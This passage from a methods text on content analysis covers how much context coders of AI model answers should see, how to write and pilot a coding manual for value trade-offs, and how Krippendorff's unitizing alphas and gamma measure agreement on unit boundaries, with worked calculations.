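The most relevant experiment is in *Context Does Matter* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2024). Online workers read replies from 40 dialogues in which one person recommended films to another, and judged whether each reply was relevant to the request and how useful it was. Some workers saw none of the preceding dialogue, some saw part and others saw all of it. The table gives Cohen's kappa for each condition.

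| Preceding dialogue | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.56 |

More context helped workers agree on relevance, which they could hardly judge without knowing the request. Workers agreed most on usefulness when they saw part of the dialogue and least when they saw all of it. Workers who judged usefulness also saw the user's next message, so they had direct feedback on the reply even when they saw nothing before it. With only 40 dialogues, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

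Workers who saw no earlier dialogue also rated more replies as relevant and useful, probably because they had no grounds for objecting. Showing them only the user's first request produced similar ratings to those from showing the whole dialogue, and took much less effort. This is a good reason to show coders of model answers the user's question, even if they don't see everything else.

Other experiments found different effects of showing context. In *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019), workers rated the emotion in spoken remarks, either in their original order or shuffled. They agreed significantly more when the remarks were shuffled, perhaps because earlier remarks influenced some workers more than others in the original order. The two groups also gave different ratings. By contrast, *Why They Link* (2026) reports that workers labeled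 the purpose of links in social media posts more accurately when they could also see part of the thread.

*ConStance* (2017) shows why agreement alone can't determine how much a coder should read, because coders can agree well within each context and still label the same tweet differently across contexts. Annotators judged the stance of tweets with different kinds of background information. Two kinds raised the number of labels on which all annotators agreed, one by 15 per cent and the other by 10 per cent. But the majority labels from six conditions all matched for only 43 per cent of the tweets.

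Some apparent unreliability comes from comparing ratings made in different contexts. *Contextual Affective Analysis* (2019) studied ratings of the sentiment that verbs convey towards the people involved. "Deserves" suggests something different in "the hero deserves appellation" than in "the boy deserves punishment". When the researchers pooled all ratings of a verb, alpha was 0.20 for one kind of sentiment and 0.28 for another. When they compared only ratings of the same phrase, alpha rose to 0.34 and 0.40. Both values are still far below the usual cut-offs, so context accounts for only part of the disagreement.

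Context may matter less when codes are totalled over a long text. *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis* had experts code 18,263 sentences from 18 British manifestos in their original order, and again about a year later in random order without the party's name. The policy positions from the two rounds had a correlation of 0.98. However, the experts could still see text around each sentence, so the study mainly tested order and anonymity. The correlation is also between positions of whole manifestos, not the codes of single sentences.

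These experiments provide limited evidence for coding model answers. None of them coded value trade-offs or isolated the effect of knowing how a text ends. No published experiment seems to vary the context given to model coders. *Routes of Reasoning* always gave GPT-5.5 the full trace with each segment.

### A test of the context unit

Researchers could test whether an answer's final advice affects how coders interpret its earlier segments. They would write a second version of each of 100 answers, changing only the final advice to its opposite. In the father's answer, segment 10 would become "respect his decision if he refuses". Coders would then say which value each earlier bullet supports. These bullets are identical in both versions, so they should receive the same codes.

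Each person should code only one version of an answer. Two groups would code the same version, to show how much the majority codes vary when the text is identical, and a third would code the version with the altered ending. If the first two groups differ on 5 per cent of the bullets, and groups with different endings differ on 15 per cent, about 10 percentage points of the difference would be due to the ending.

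Researchers could use the same answers to compare all four contexts in the table on segment 8. For each context, they should report alpha and the share of segments whose majority code changes. They should also have someone check a sample of the changes, because a change could be a correction or a new error.

Model coders need a version of the test that gives them one unit per request. If a model codes all nine units in one response, its code for the first unit becomes part of the context for the second. Comparing the two arrangements would show whether earlier codes affect later ones.

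### A recommended default

Until such tests exist, it is safest to code each answer in two passes. In the first pass, coders read each reason with its list, its heading and the user's question, and code it while the final advice is hidden. In the second, they read the question and the whole answer, and code the advice, any caveats and the overall result, without changing their earlier codes. For the father's answer, coders would code the five bullets before learning that the model advises telling the doctor.

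The researcher should keep the system prompt on file and consider it when interpreting the results, but normally withhold it from coders. Coders need to see it if they are judging whether the model followed the prompt's instructions, or if the answer refers to the prompt.

Other exceptions depend on the answer or the research question:

- If an answer opens with its recommendation, hide the opening in the first pass.
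- If an answer has no lists or headings, show the paragraph instead, and add the next one if a sentence runs on from it.
- If a segment refers to something elsewhere, such as "the second option above", show that passage too.
- If the answer comes late in a conversation, include the earlier turns it depends on.
- If the study only counts values that the text names outright, the segment and its heading are enough.
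- If the whole answer is the recording unit, a single pass with the user's question is sufficient.

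## Writing the coding manual

In both passes, coders work alone from the coding manual, the written rules for dividing a text and assigning codes. The manual has one entry for each code. If the researcher leaves a rule out of an entry, coders have to invent their own, and their rules may differ.

### The parts of an entry

*Codebook Development for Team-Based Qualitative Analysis* (MacQueen, McLellan and colleagues, 1998) gives each entry six parts: a label, a brief definition, a full definition, instructions on when to use the code, instructions on when not to use it, and examples. Codes for value trade-offs also need a list of borderline cases, because a model may put one value first only tentatively or under some condition.

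The table gives a complete entry for "safety outweighs autonomy". Its examples come from an invented answer about an 80-year-old woman who insists on climbing a ladder. If they came from the answer about the father who still drives, coders could copy the code for that answer from the manual, and it would be useless for testing the entry.

| Part | Text of the entry |
|---|---|
| Label | Safety outweighs autonomy |
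| Brief definition | The model puts protecting people from harm ahead of someone's own choice |
| Full definition | The model recommends an action, or states a priority, that protects anyone from physical harm at the cost of a choice belonging to the person the question is about. Such choices include who may know private facts about that person |
| Use it when | The advice overrides the person's wishes for the sake of safety, or the text says outright that safety matters more. Copy any condition into a separate field |
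| Don't use it when | The text only gives a reason for safety, only asks or tries to persuade the person, or only reports a law |
| Example | "If she keeps climbing it, take the ladder away." Condition: she keeps climbing it |
| Counterexample | "Falls are dangerous at her age." This is a reason for safety, but nobody's choice gives way |
| Borderline cases | "You might consider taking the ladder away" counts, because tentative advice is still advice. "Warn her that you may take it away" doesn't count, because the model hasn't advised doing it |

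Political scientists already make distinctions like the one between a warning and an action. He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, describe a scheme for coding news reports in which a hunger strike is coded as a threat when someone announces it, a protest when it takes place, and a concession when it ends. All three reports contain the words "hunger strike", so a coder who relies on keywords will get two of them wrong.

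### The order of decisions

Coders shouldn't begin by asking whether a unit fits this entry. They should answer four questions about it, in this order:

1. Is the unit relevant? It is if it gives a reason, a piece of advice or a caveat.
2. Which values on the list does it invoke?
3. Does it support each value, oppose it or merely mention it?
4. Does it rank one value over another, and under what condition?

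Coders answer these questions for the reasons in the first pass, and for the advice and caveats in the second. Segments 7 to 11 of the answer about the father are coded as follows.

| Unit | Relevant? | Values | Stance | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7: a crash is more likely | Yes | Safety | Supports it | None |
| 8: others never agreed to the risk | Yes | Safety | Supports it | None |
| 9–10: suggest a test, tell the doctor if he refuses | Yes | Safety, autonomy | Supports safety, and opposes his wish for secrecy if he refuses | Safety outweighs autonomy, if he refuses the test |
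| 11: laws differ | Yes | None | – | – |

The sample entry therefore applies only to the joined unit 9–10. If the units were sentences, segment 10 would receive the code but segment 9 wouldn't, because asking the father leaves the decision with him. The model's answer contains no advice for what to do if he takes the test and fails, so coders should enter only "he refuses the test" as the condition.

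Segment 8 is the hardest test of the definition. "Never agreed" refers to consent, so a coder could say that the segment invokes the autonomy of other road users. The full definition rules this out by limiting autonomy to the person the question is about. If the definition used a looser phrase, such as "a person's choice", coders could defend either reading.

Asking separate questions lets the researcher see where coders disagree. If two coders choose from a single list and code 20 of 100 units differently, the researcher can't tell what they disagreed about. If they had answered the four questions instead, the researcher might have found that 2 of the disagreements began with relevance, 3 with the value, 1 with the stance and 14 with the ranking. The researcher could then revise the ranking rule and keep the value definitions as they are.

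*Several codes for one unit.* A bullet can give reasons for two values. Segment 5, on shopping and seeing friends, supports autonomy, and would also support friendship if that were on the list. Coders should answer yes or no for each value. This makes each value a separate attribute, which satisfies Krippendorff's rule that the codes for one attribute be mutually exclusive. For the ranking, coders should choose one result per conflict.

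Some answers will contain a conflict that the list doesn't cover, such as loyalty against fairness. The manual needs a residual code for these answers, with its own definition, for example "two values conflict, and at least one of them isn't on the list". In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) warn that coders may use a category too often or too rarely if the manual defines it mainly by what it excludes. They had a Llama model apply a published manual on political violence in Pakistan. Of the twelve categories, "Other" had the lowest F1 score, 0.40.

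The code *"No conflict here"* records that the coder looked for a conflict and found none. It applies to "Put a rubber mat under the ladder", which protects the woman and leaves her free to climb. Without this code, a coder who has to name a winner will invent a conflict, and a blank field could mean either that the coder found no conflict or that they skipped the field. "Can't tell" should be a separate code for units whose wording leaves it unclear whether there is a conflict.

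*Long lists.* Nair and Wang's list contained 301 values, too many definitions for anyone to keep in mind. Coders can first choose a family, such as "freedom and privacy", and then a value within it. The broad choice needs less instruction, at least for models. When He and colleagues gave four small models only the category names, the models scored 0.89 on average at sorting events into cooperation and conflict, but 0.46 with fifteen categories.

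If the list is divided into families, a coder who chooses the wrong family never sees the right value, so codes that people could confuse should stay together. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) gives the example of a model that is given only the definition of "assassination" and applies it to a drone strike, because it was not given the manual's separate category for assassination by drone.

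### Piloting the manual

Researchers find the gaps in a draft manual by having two or more coders apply it independently to the same small sample. For each disagreement, the researchers then work out what rule each coder was following.

Suppose one coder marks "suggest an eye test" as safety outweighing autonomy and another doesn't. Both have read the answer correctly, but the first goes by the purpose of the advice and the second by who decides. A new rule, "go by who ends up deciding", would settle this case and every other offer, request and suggestion, while the note "segment 9 is not a ranking" would settle only this case.

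Tai and Li sort disagreements into four kinds, which call for different responses. They compare a model's codes with existing human codes, but the same sorting works for disagreements between two human coders.

| What went wrong | What to do |
|---|---|
| The coder misapplied a clear rule | Train or replace the coder, and leave the manual alone |
| The rule is vague, incomplete or contradictory | Rewrite it |
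| The code used as the standard is wrong or inconsistent | Correct the standard |
| The manual's definition of the concept doesn't decide the case | Decide what the study is meant to measure, and record the decision |

The researchers revising the manual look at five to ten texts for each recurring error and rewrite an entry only if the same fault explains the error in most of them. They change one entry at a time to see the effect of each change, and test every version on texts they didn't use to diagnose the errors.

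Early disagreement between coders is normal. *Reliability in Coding Open-Ended Data* (Hruschka, Schwartz and colleagues, 2004) reviewed three HIV studies with participants in the United States and Zimbabwe. The coding teams at first coded the same material very differently, but after rounds of revising the manual and recoding, most codes reached a kappa of about 0.8 or more. Coders who get a low kappa for "safety outweighs autonomy" at first may therefore still be able to code it reliably once the manual is revised.

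The later figures should be interpreted carefully, because coders who have spent weeks discussing hard cases remember what they decided. Tai and Li describe a manual for coding how politicians claim credit for the results of European summits. Its original team reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and revision, but independent coders who had only the published manual reached about 0.43. Much of the gap probably arose because the original coders relied on unwritten conventions, though the teams may also have differed in skill.

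Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, measured how one revision of a coding manual changed agreement between coders. When three doctoral students used the original manual to code 100 texts for whether they discussed an adversary's domestic politics, alpha was about 0.27. The revised manual had clearer definitions, explicit inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance for mixed cases. Alpha then rose to 0.64, just below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions.

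The three coders were also the study's authors, and they coded the same texts both times, so memory and their part in writing the new rules may have raised their agreement. But memory can't explain why most of the recent language models in the study also came to agree more with the three coders, so some of the improvement probably came from the rules themselves.

Models can also help find texts for a pilot. Nakamura and colleagues had 13 models code texts from 14 political science studies and measured how much the models disagreed on each text, from 0 (all gave the same code) to 0.5 (an even split). In the seven studies where people agreed more, average model disagreement was 0.075 for texts on which all three people agreed and 0.250 for texts that divided them. Nakamura and colleagues suggest starting with a small random sample and then reviewing the texts on which models split. The random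 sample is still necessary because the models won't split on an answer they all misread in the same way.

### When the reader is a language model

A language model used as a coder doesn't attend the coders' training sessions, so it depends on the written manual even more than a new human coder does. It has also learned strong associations with words like "safety" from its training data. Researchers therefore have to check both that the manual is complete and that the model applies it.

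Halterman and Keith propose a format that both people and programs can read. Each entry has a label, a one-sentence definition, clarifications of what belongs and what doesn't, and positive and negative examples with explanations. A general instruction comes first, and a reminder of the permitted answers comes last. The parts resemble those that MacQueen and colleagues recommended for human coders.

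Rewriting existing manuals in this format raised weighted F1 on protest reports from 0.51 to 0.65 for one model and from 0.48 to 0.61 for another. It made almost no difference for party manifestos, where no score exceeded 0.21. The manifesto task had up to 142 categories and units of about 16 words, so a study with hundreds of value codes and sentence-length units would resemble it more than the protest task.

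#### Testing whether a model applies the rules

Halterman and Keith also devised seven tests of whether a model follows a manual. Four of them need no human codes:

- The model uses only labels that exist in the manual.
- It gives the right label to a definition copied from the manual.
- It gives the right label to an example copied from the manual.
- Its codes stay the same when the entries appear in a different order.

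Passing the two copying tests shows only that the model can find a passage in the manual. The remaining three tests, which need coded texts, are harder. In one, the researchers add a rule that a category doesn't apply if the document discusses an elephant, and add a sentence about supporting elephants to the document. They test the model with the rule, the sentence, both and neither, and it should drop the category only when both are present. In another test, they replace the labels with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1", and in the last, they attach each label to a different definition.

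Both models given the three harder tests did badly. One of them also labeled a sentence about education funding as welfare, although the manual included the line "This category excludes education." A model with the same weakness might apply "safety outweighs autonomy" to segment 11 because it mentions laws on unfit drivers, despite the instruction to leave out units that only report a law.

In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested a small Mistral model by attaching the definitions of protest categories to different labels. The model followed the new definitions in 11 per cent of cases and kept the original labels in 56 per cent. Further training on human codes made models more accurate, mostly by making them better at reproducing the old codes, but it didn't reliably make them follow the definitions more often.

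The sample entry has this kind of weak point because its definition of autonomy includes deciding who may know private facts, which many people would call privacy. A model that relies on the label instead of the definition could overlook the father's request for secrecy. To test for this, a researcher can rename the code "V1", leave the definition unchanged and compare the results. If they differ, a more literal label might help, such as "safety outweighs choice or secrecy".

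He and colleagues tested how the manual's level of detail and the order of its entries affect coding. Average scores on the fifteen-category task rose from 0.46 with label names alone to 0.57 with short definitions and 0.63 with added examples and rules for difficult cases. Reversing the order of the entries in the most detailed manual changed 21 per cent of the codes, although the share of correct codes stayed at about 62 per cent. Since that share does not show which codes changed, a researcher who wants to know which value prevails in particular answers should run the manual in several orders and examine the units whose codes change.

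These weaknesses may be smaller in current models. Halterman and Keith used models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and He and colleagues used four with 7 to 9 billion. Nakamura and colleagues tested 13 models, including much stronger ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and all but the oldest agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. However, a model can agree with people without following the definitions, because it can reach the same codes from the labels. The more detailed manual made two of the small models worse. The tests take little enough work to run on whichever model a study will use.

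#### Adapting the manual

Researchers should write each exclusion as a separate rule with a counterexample, because models miss exclusions. They should recode the examples after every revision. Mishra and colleagues found that changing the labels on examples shifted a model's codes towards the new labels, and that examples matching the new definitions made the model follow those definitions more often. An old example that contradicts a new rule can therefore undo the revision.

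When a language model applies the manual, the researcher also has to record the model version, prompt and sampling settings. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, treats these three together as the coder, since a change in any of them can change the codes. Companies also update and withdraw their models, so the researcher should report the date of the coding.

One manual may not suit human and model coders equally well. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) reports that manuals revised by models with targeted advice from experts worked better for model coders than one that experts had refined for months, and warns that people may find such manuals harder to use. If a study needs two versions, both should use the same definitions and exclusions, or the human and model coders will measure different things.

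In *What is a protest anyway?* (2025), Halterman and Keith separate errors in defining a category from errors in applying it. A more accurate model makes fewer errors of application, but it won't make up for an incomplete definition. If the sample entry didn't count secrecy as a matter of autonomy, even a coder who applied it perfectly would find no conflict in an answer that advised the user to tell the doctor and left every other decision to the father.

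### Distinctions that revision can remove

Deleting a distinction is the easiest way to end a disagreement about it, but doing so can remove information the study needs. Suppose coders agree that the answer about the father advises telling the doctor, but one records the condition as "he refuses the test" and the other as "he won't cooperate". Removing the condition field would raise agreement, but the answer would then get the same code as "tell the doctor today", and the study could no longer show how often models give a person a chance to act first.

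Forcing unclear cases into a category has a similar effect. Nakamura and colleagues point out that a rule such as "code every unclear text as zero" may raise agreement at the expense of validity. They recommend reporting a range instead:

lowest share = clear cases with the code / all cases

highest share = (clear cases with the code + unclear cases) / all cases

If safety clearly prevails in 180 answers out of 300, clearly doesn't in 90, and could be read either way in the other 30, then it prevails in between 60 and 70 per cent of answers. Under the forced rule, the study would report exactly 60 per cent, and its coders would agree more closely. The range depends on correctly judging which answers are unclear, so Nakamura and colleagues advise treating an answer as unclear whenever another reading is defensible.

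Researchers can protect a distinction by keeping pairs of answers that differ only in that respect, such as the original answer about the father and a version in which segment 10 reads "tell the doctor". New coders apply each revision of the manual to both answers. If the two start to receive the same code, the revision has removed the distinction, even if agreement has improved. If codes are too rare or too hard to report separately, researchers can keep them in the data and merge them in the analysis, where readers can see and undo the merger.

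## Measuring whether coders agree on where a unit begins and ends

A revised manual can require coders to keep advice together with its condition, but they still have to judge which sentences state the condition, so researchers need to measure whether they agree on unit boundaries. Ordinary alpha can't measure this because it requires a shared list of units, which coders who mark their own passages don't have.

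Suppose the manual has no rules yet for headings or caveats, and two coders mark every passage about safety in the answer about the father who still drives.

| Coder | Reasons | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| A | Segments 6–8 (words 51–80) | Segments 9–10 (words 81–100) |
| B | Segments 7–8 (words 61–80) | Segments 9–11 (words 81–110) |

Both coders found a passage of reasons and a passage of advice, but coder A included the heading "Safety on the road" and coder B included the caveat about local law. None of A's passages has the same start and end as any of B's, so ordinary alpha has no units to compare.

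### Why cutting the text into words is a poor solution

A researcher could create a shared list by treating each word as a unit with the code "marked" or "unmarked". Ordinary alpha for the 120 words would then be about 0.66. But this method records coder A's one decision about the heading as ten separate disagreements.

Mathet, Widlöcher and Métivier (2015), in *The Unified and Holistic Method Gamma (γ) for Inter-Annotator Agreement Measure*, describe four further problems with cutting a text into small pieces:

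- Two adjacent units look the same as one long unit. If coder B had marked segments 6 to 10 as a single passage, every word would match, although A separated the reasons from the advice.
- A missed unit can cost no more than a misplaced boundary. Overlooking a ten-word piece of advice counts the same as leaving out a ten-word heading.
- Coders get credit for all the text that neither of them marked, which may be most of a long answer.
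- Each word can have only one code, so units can't overlap unless the researcher adds a new code for every combination.

### Counting units and matching percentages

According to Krippendorff, Harold Guetzkow was the first to address the reliability of unitizing, in 1950. Guetzkow's U compares the number of units that two coders found:

U = difference between the two coders' numbers of units / sum of the two numbers

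Coders A and B each marked two passages, so U is (2 − 2) / (2 + 2) = 0, its best value, even though none of their passages match. U would still be 0 if B had marked only the expression of sympathy in segment 1 and the offer of help in segment 12. So a high U shows that coders divided a text differently, but they may also have done so when U is 0.

Charles Osgood (1959) and Ole Holsti (1969) used a percentage index instead:

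index = 2 × number of matching selections / total number of selections by both coders

For coders A and B, the result depends on what counts as a selection. If a match requires identical passages, the index is 0 per cent. If each segment counts separately, each coder selected five segments and four of them match, so the index is 2 × 4 / 10, or 80 per cent. A researcher who compares all 120 words, including the unmarked ones, finds that the coders marked the same 40 and left the same 60 unmarked, a match of 83 per cent.

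Krippendorff objects that the index was meant for units defined in advance. It can't handle units of different lengths that partly overlap. Like other percentages, it also ignores chance, which is why González-Prieto, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement*, reject it as a measure of reliability. If the answer contained another 1,080 words that neither coder marked, the match between A and B would rise from 83 to 98 per cent even if their passages stayed the same.

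### How Krippendorff's unitizing measures developed

In 1995 Krippendorff proposed a version of alpha for coders who set their own boundaries. Mathet and colleagues call it the first chance-corrected coefficient to measure agreement on both units and codes. It was so complicated that few researchers used it.

In 2013, Krippendorff offered a simpler version in the first printing of his textbook's third edition. He withdrew it after Stéphane Bouvry, Yann Mathet and Antoine Widlöcher tested it on artificial data and found that it did not respond to some disagreements as it should.

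Mathet and colleagues also describe a paradox in the 2013 version, which squared the lengths of mismatched stretches. Suppose two coders give different codes to units that are each 100 words long. If the units overlap by 80 words and each extends 20 words beyond the other, the mismatch is 80² + 20² + 20² = 7,200. If the coders agree completely on the boundaries, the mismatch rises to 100² = 10,000. In their full example, better agreement on boundaries lowered alpha from 0.107 to −0.287. Adding the lengths without squaring them avoids this problem, because the mismatch then falls from 120 words to 100 when the boundaries agree.

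Krippendorff and the Caen researchers developed the current family of measures, published in 2016. Four of its coefficients matter here. Each appears below with a descriptive name, used for convenience, followed by Krippendorff's symbol.

- *Whole-unit alpha* (Uα) measures agreement on units and codes together. It compares each unit as a whole and ignores text that neither coder marked.
- *Full-text alpha* (uα) measures how much of the whole text the coders treated alike, by length. They match where they gave the same code or both left the text unmarked.
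- *Relevance alpha* (|uα) measures agreement on which text is relevant. It uses only the difference between marked and unmarked text.
- *Code alpha* (cuα) measures agreement on codes in the text that both coders marked.

### Calculating relevance alpha for the example

The formulas for relevance alpha with two coders use four quantities. Each coder's copy of the text counts separately, so the 120-word answer has a total length of 240 words.

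| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| T | Total length of both copies | 240 |
| G | Words left unmarked in the two copies | 70 + 70 = 140 |
| B | Words that both coders left unmarked, counted in both copies | 2 × 60 = 120 |
| S | G plus the squared length of every marked unit | 140 + 30² + 20² + 20² + 30² = 2,740 |

observed disagreement = 2 × (G − B) / T

expected disagreement = 2 × G × (T − G) / (T² − S)

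Observed disagreement is 2 × 20 / 240, or about 0.167. Expected disagreement is 2 × 140 × 100 / (57,600 − 2,740), or about 0.510. Relevance alpha uses the same formula as ordinary alpha, so it is 1 − 0.167/0.510, or about 0.67.

The squared lengths in S keep the calculation from pairing a unit with itself. A 30-word unit would otherwise add 30 × 30 = 900 matching pairs, which aren't agreement by chance. Unmarked text isn't a unit, so the formula removes only the pairing of each unmarked word with itself.

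#### The same disagreement with fixed segments

Now suppose a program fixes the twelve segments in advance and the coders only decide whether each one concerns safety. They disagree on segments 6 and 11, so observed disagreement is again 2/12, or 0.167. Of their 24 codes, 10 are "yes" and 14 are "no", which gives an expected disagreement of 2 × 10 × 14 / (24 × 23), or about 0.507. Ordinary alpha is also about 0.67.

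So fixing the segments only turned the coders' disagreement over the heading and the caveat from one about boundaries into one about codes. If a study replaces units of meaning with sentences and reports that boundary agreement is perfect, readers should check whether agreement on codes has fallen.

#### How technical choices affect the result

*Krippendorff's Alpha-reliabilities for Unitizing a Continuum* (Mathet, 2016) explains how to use a free program that calculates the whole family of alpha coefficients for unitizing. The researcher enters one line per unit, with the coder's name, the code, and where the unit starts and ends. When units are fixed and every coder has coded all of them, the program's full-text alpha and code alpha equal ordinary alpha.

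Unless the researcher enters the length of the text, the program treats the end of the last marked unit as the end of the text. In the example, it would drop the final ten words, which neither coder marked, and relevance alpha would be 0.65 instead of 0.67. Measuring lengths in segments instead of words would give 0.68. Only 0.65 is below Krippendorff's cut-off of 0.667 for tentative conclusions, although the coders marked the same passages each time. A value this close to a cut-off shouldn't decide whether a manual is good enough.

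### When coders mark the same words but different units

Relevance alpha can be perfect even when coders disagree about the units. Suppose coder B marks segments 6 to 10 as one passage, while A still separates the reasons in segments 6 to 8 from the advice in segments 9 and 10. Both coders marked the same words, so relevance alpha is 1. Krippendorff acknowledges that adding up overlapping lengths ignores such differences.

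Whole-unit alpha detects them. If all units have the same code, its two parts are:

observed disagreement = sum of the mismatches / number of comparisons

expected disagreement = sum of (a² + b²) / sum of (a + b), over all pairs of units

Each pair of overlapping units is one comparison, and its mismatch is the number of words that are in only one of the two units. A unit that overlaps nothing is also one comparison, with a mismatch of twice its length. The second formula gives the average mismatch if one unit of length *a* slid word by word past another of length *b*, whether the units come from the same coder or different coders. For units of four and six words, that average is (16 + 36) / 10 = 5.2 words.

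In the coders' original passages, the reasons differ by ten words and the advice by ten, so observed disagreement is 10. The four units are 30, 20, 20 and 30 words long, which makes expected disagreement 26. Whole-unit alpha is 1 − 10/26, or about 0.62.

If coder B marks one 50-word passage, it overlaps both of A's passages, with mismatches of 20 and 30 words. Observed disagreement is 25 and expected disagreement is 38, so whole-unit alpha is about 0.34.

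| Coder B's units | Guetzkow's U | Matching words | Relevance alpha | Whole-unit alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segments 7–8 and 9–11 | 0 | 83% | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Segments 6–10 as one unit | 0.33 | 100% | 1 | 0.34 |

Which version of coder B agrees better with coder A depends on the study. In a study of how much text a model gives to safety, the version with one long passage agrees better, because both coders then report 50 words in the same place. In a study of how models resolve value conflicts, the version with two passages agrees better, because both coders separate the advice from the reasons.

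### Why the four alphas differ on the same data

In Krippendorff's example, two coders mark units in a text of length 76, which can be treated as 76 words. They mark nine units between them and use five codes, numbered 1 to 5. The table shows the lengths used in his printed calculations.

| One coder's unit | Other coder's unit | Overlap | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 words, code 1 | 15 words, code 1 | 15 | 0 |
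| 15 words, code 1 | 13 words, code 3 | 5 | 23 |
| 3 words, code 5 | None | 0 | 6 |
| 10 words, code 2 | 5 words, code 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 words, code 4 | 5 words, code 4 | 5 | 0 |

When codes differ, whole-unit alpha also counts the overlap as a mismatch. In the second comparison, 10 and 8 words fall outside the overlap and the 5 words inside it have different codes, so the mismatch totals 23 words. The four measures use different parts of this information.

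| Measure | Text covered | Observed disagreement | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-unit | 56 of 76 words | 7.8 words per comparison | 15.2 words | 0.488 |
| Full-text | All 76 words | 36 of 76 words (47%) | 72% | 0.343 |
| Relevance | All 76 words | 26 of 76 words (34%) | 52% | 0.337 |
| Code | 30 of 76 words | 10 of 30 words (33%) | 62% | 0.459 |

Relevance alpha is low because 26 of the words were marked by only one coder. Full-text alpha also counts the ten words with conflicting codes as disagreements, but having more codes raises the disagreement expected by chance, so the two effects nearly cancel out. Whole-unit alpha is higher partly because two of its five comparisons match perfectly, and a match between two short units counts as much as one between two long ones.

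Code alpha leaves out the 26 words that only one coder marked, and it would stay the same if each coder had marked several more passages that the other missed. It therefore measures how well coders distinguish codes once both have marked a passage, but not how reliably they find passages to mark. Krippendorff's text gives code alpha's coverage as 60/152, or 29 per cent, but this is a misprint for 39 per cent.

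All of these values are for codes treated as unordered categories. Treating the codes as points on a scale raises whole-unit alpha to 0.616 and code alpha to 0.744. Krippendorff says that the agreement in this example would not meet any standard.

### Matching units with gamma

Gamma, the measure that Mathet and colleagues proposed in 2015, first matches one coder's units with another's. It allows one coder's units to overlap or lie inside each other, which the program for the unitizing alphas does not. A study might need this if a passage of advice contains a smaller trade-off with its own code.

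For any two units, the difference in position is:

positional difference = ((difference between starts + difference between ends) / (sum of the two lengths))²

A difference in codes adds between 0 and 1, depending on how unlike the codes are. Leaving a unit unmatched costs 1. A program searches for the set of matches with the lowest total cost and divides this cost by the average number of units per coder. Mathet and colleagues call the result the disorder, and define gamma as:

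gamma = 1 − (observed disorder / expected disorder)

In coder A and B's original passages, the ten-word difference in the reasons adds (10/50)² = 0.04 to the total, and so does the one in the advice. Dividing the total of 0.08 by two units per coder gives a disorder of 0.04. If B instead marks segments 6 to 10 as one unit, matching it with A's reasons adds (20/80)², or about 0.06, and leaving A's advice unmatched adds 1. The coders now average 1.5 units each, so disorder rises to about 0.71.

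The program estimates expected disorder from random versions of the coders' own markings. For a single text, it cuts a coder's sequence of units at a random point and swaps the two parts. For several texts, it compares one coder's markings of one text with another coder's markings of a different text. In one of Mathet and colleagues' calculations, 16 random versions were enough to estimate expected disorder to within 2 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

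Mathet and colleagues recommend using all the texts in a study to estimate chance. If no coder finds loyalty in the answer about the father, the answer probably doesn't discuss it, but the coders could still have used that code. If random versions from a large set of answers had an average disorder of 0.8, gamma would be 0.95 for the original passages and about 0.11 for the version with one long unit.

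Gamma can also match units that don't touch. If coder A marks only segment 9 as the advice and coder B marks only segment 10, the penalty is 1 for matching them and 2 for leaving both unmatched, so gamma matches them as two versions of the same advice. The unitizing alphas measure no overlap between the passages, although both coders may have noticed the same decision.

But gamma's tolerance of small differences can be a problem when a few words change the meaning. Suppose coder A marks a ten-word sentence that ends with "if he refuses", and B marks only the first seven words. The positional difference between their units is (3/17)², or about 0.03, but B left out the condition under which safety takes priority. Alpha by length would count only three mismatched words. Researchers should check separately whether coders included the same conditions.

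#### What the tests of gamma show

Mathet and colleagues compared gamma with other measures by adding artificial errors to a set of units. When the only error was splitting units into more and more parts, gamma fell from 1 to about 0.2, while the 2013 version of full-text alpha and the code alpha they tested both stayed at 1. When the only errors were wrong codes for fixed units, gamma gave almost the same results as code alpha.

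These tests favour gamma somewhat, because its creators designed them for tasks in which units must stay whole and short units matter as much as long ones. The creators also tested the full-text coefficient that Krippendorff has since replaced, not the current whole-unit alpha. Like gamma, whole-unit alpha detects the split passage in the example.

*The Agreement Measure γcat a Complement to γ Focused on Categorization* (Mathet, 2017) added a measure of agreement on the codes of matched units. Comparing codes wherever units overlap can count a boundary disagreement as a coding disagreement, which gamma-cat avoids. Suppose coder A marks segments 7 and 8 as reasons for safety and segments 9 and 10 as a trade-off, while coder B ends the reasons after segment 9. The coders found the same two units with the same codes, but code alpha counts segment 9, a quarter of the 40 words they both marked,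 as a coding disagreement. Gamma-cat counts no coding disagreement, because the coders disagree only about the boundary, in this case whether the eye test is part of the advice.

### Measuring distances between boundaries

Relevance alpha can't be calculated if coders divide a whole answer into consecutive passages and leave nothing unmarked. Computational linguists often compare such divisions using boundary-distance measures. Generalized Hamming Distance adds up penalties for inserting, deleting and moving boundaries until one division matches the other. WindowDiff moves a fixed-size window through the text and counts the positions where the two divisions have different numbers of boundaries inside it. It is based on an older measure, Pk.

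The answer about the father has twelve segments and so eleven possible boundaries, which means a window covering three boundaries can take nine positions. If coder A divides the answer only after segment 5 and coder B only after segment 6, their boundary counts differ in two of the nine positions. If B marks no boundary, the counts differ in three positions, and if B's only boundary is after segment 10, they differ in five. A near miss therefore counts as a smaller disagreement than a distant one.

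Researchers developed these distance measures to compare a program's output with a reference, and they don't correct for chance. In Mathet and colleagues' simulations of boundary shifts, WindowDiff and Generalized Hamming Distance agreement scores never fell below about 0.4, even when the boundaries were random, while gamma fell to about 0. The distance measures also don't account for codes. They can show how far apart coders place boundaries, but they are a poor basis for accepting a coding manual.

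### Boundary agreement in published studies

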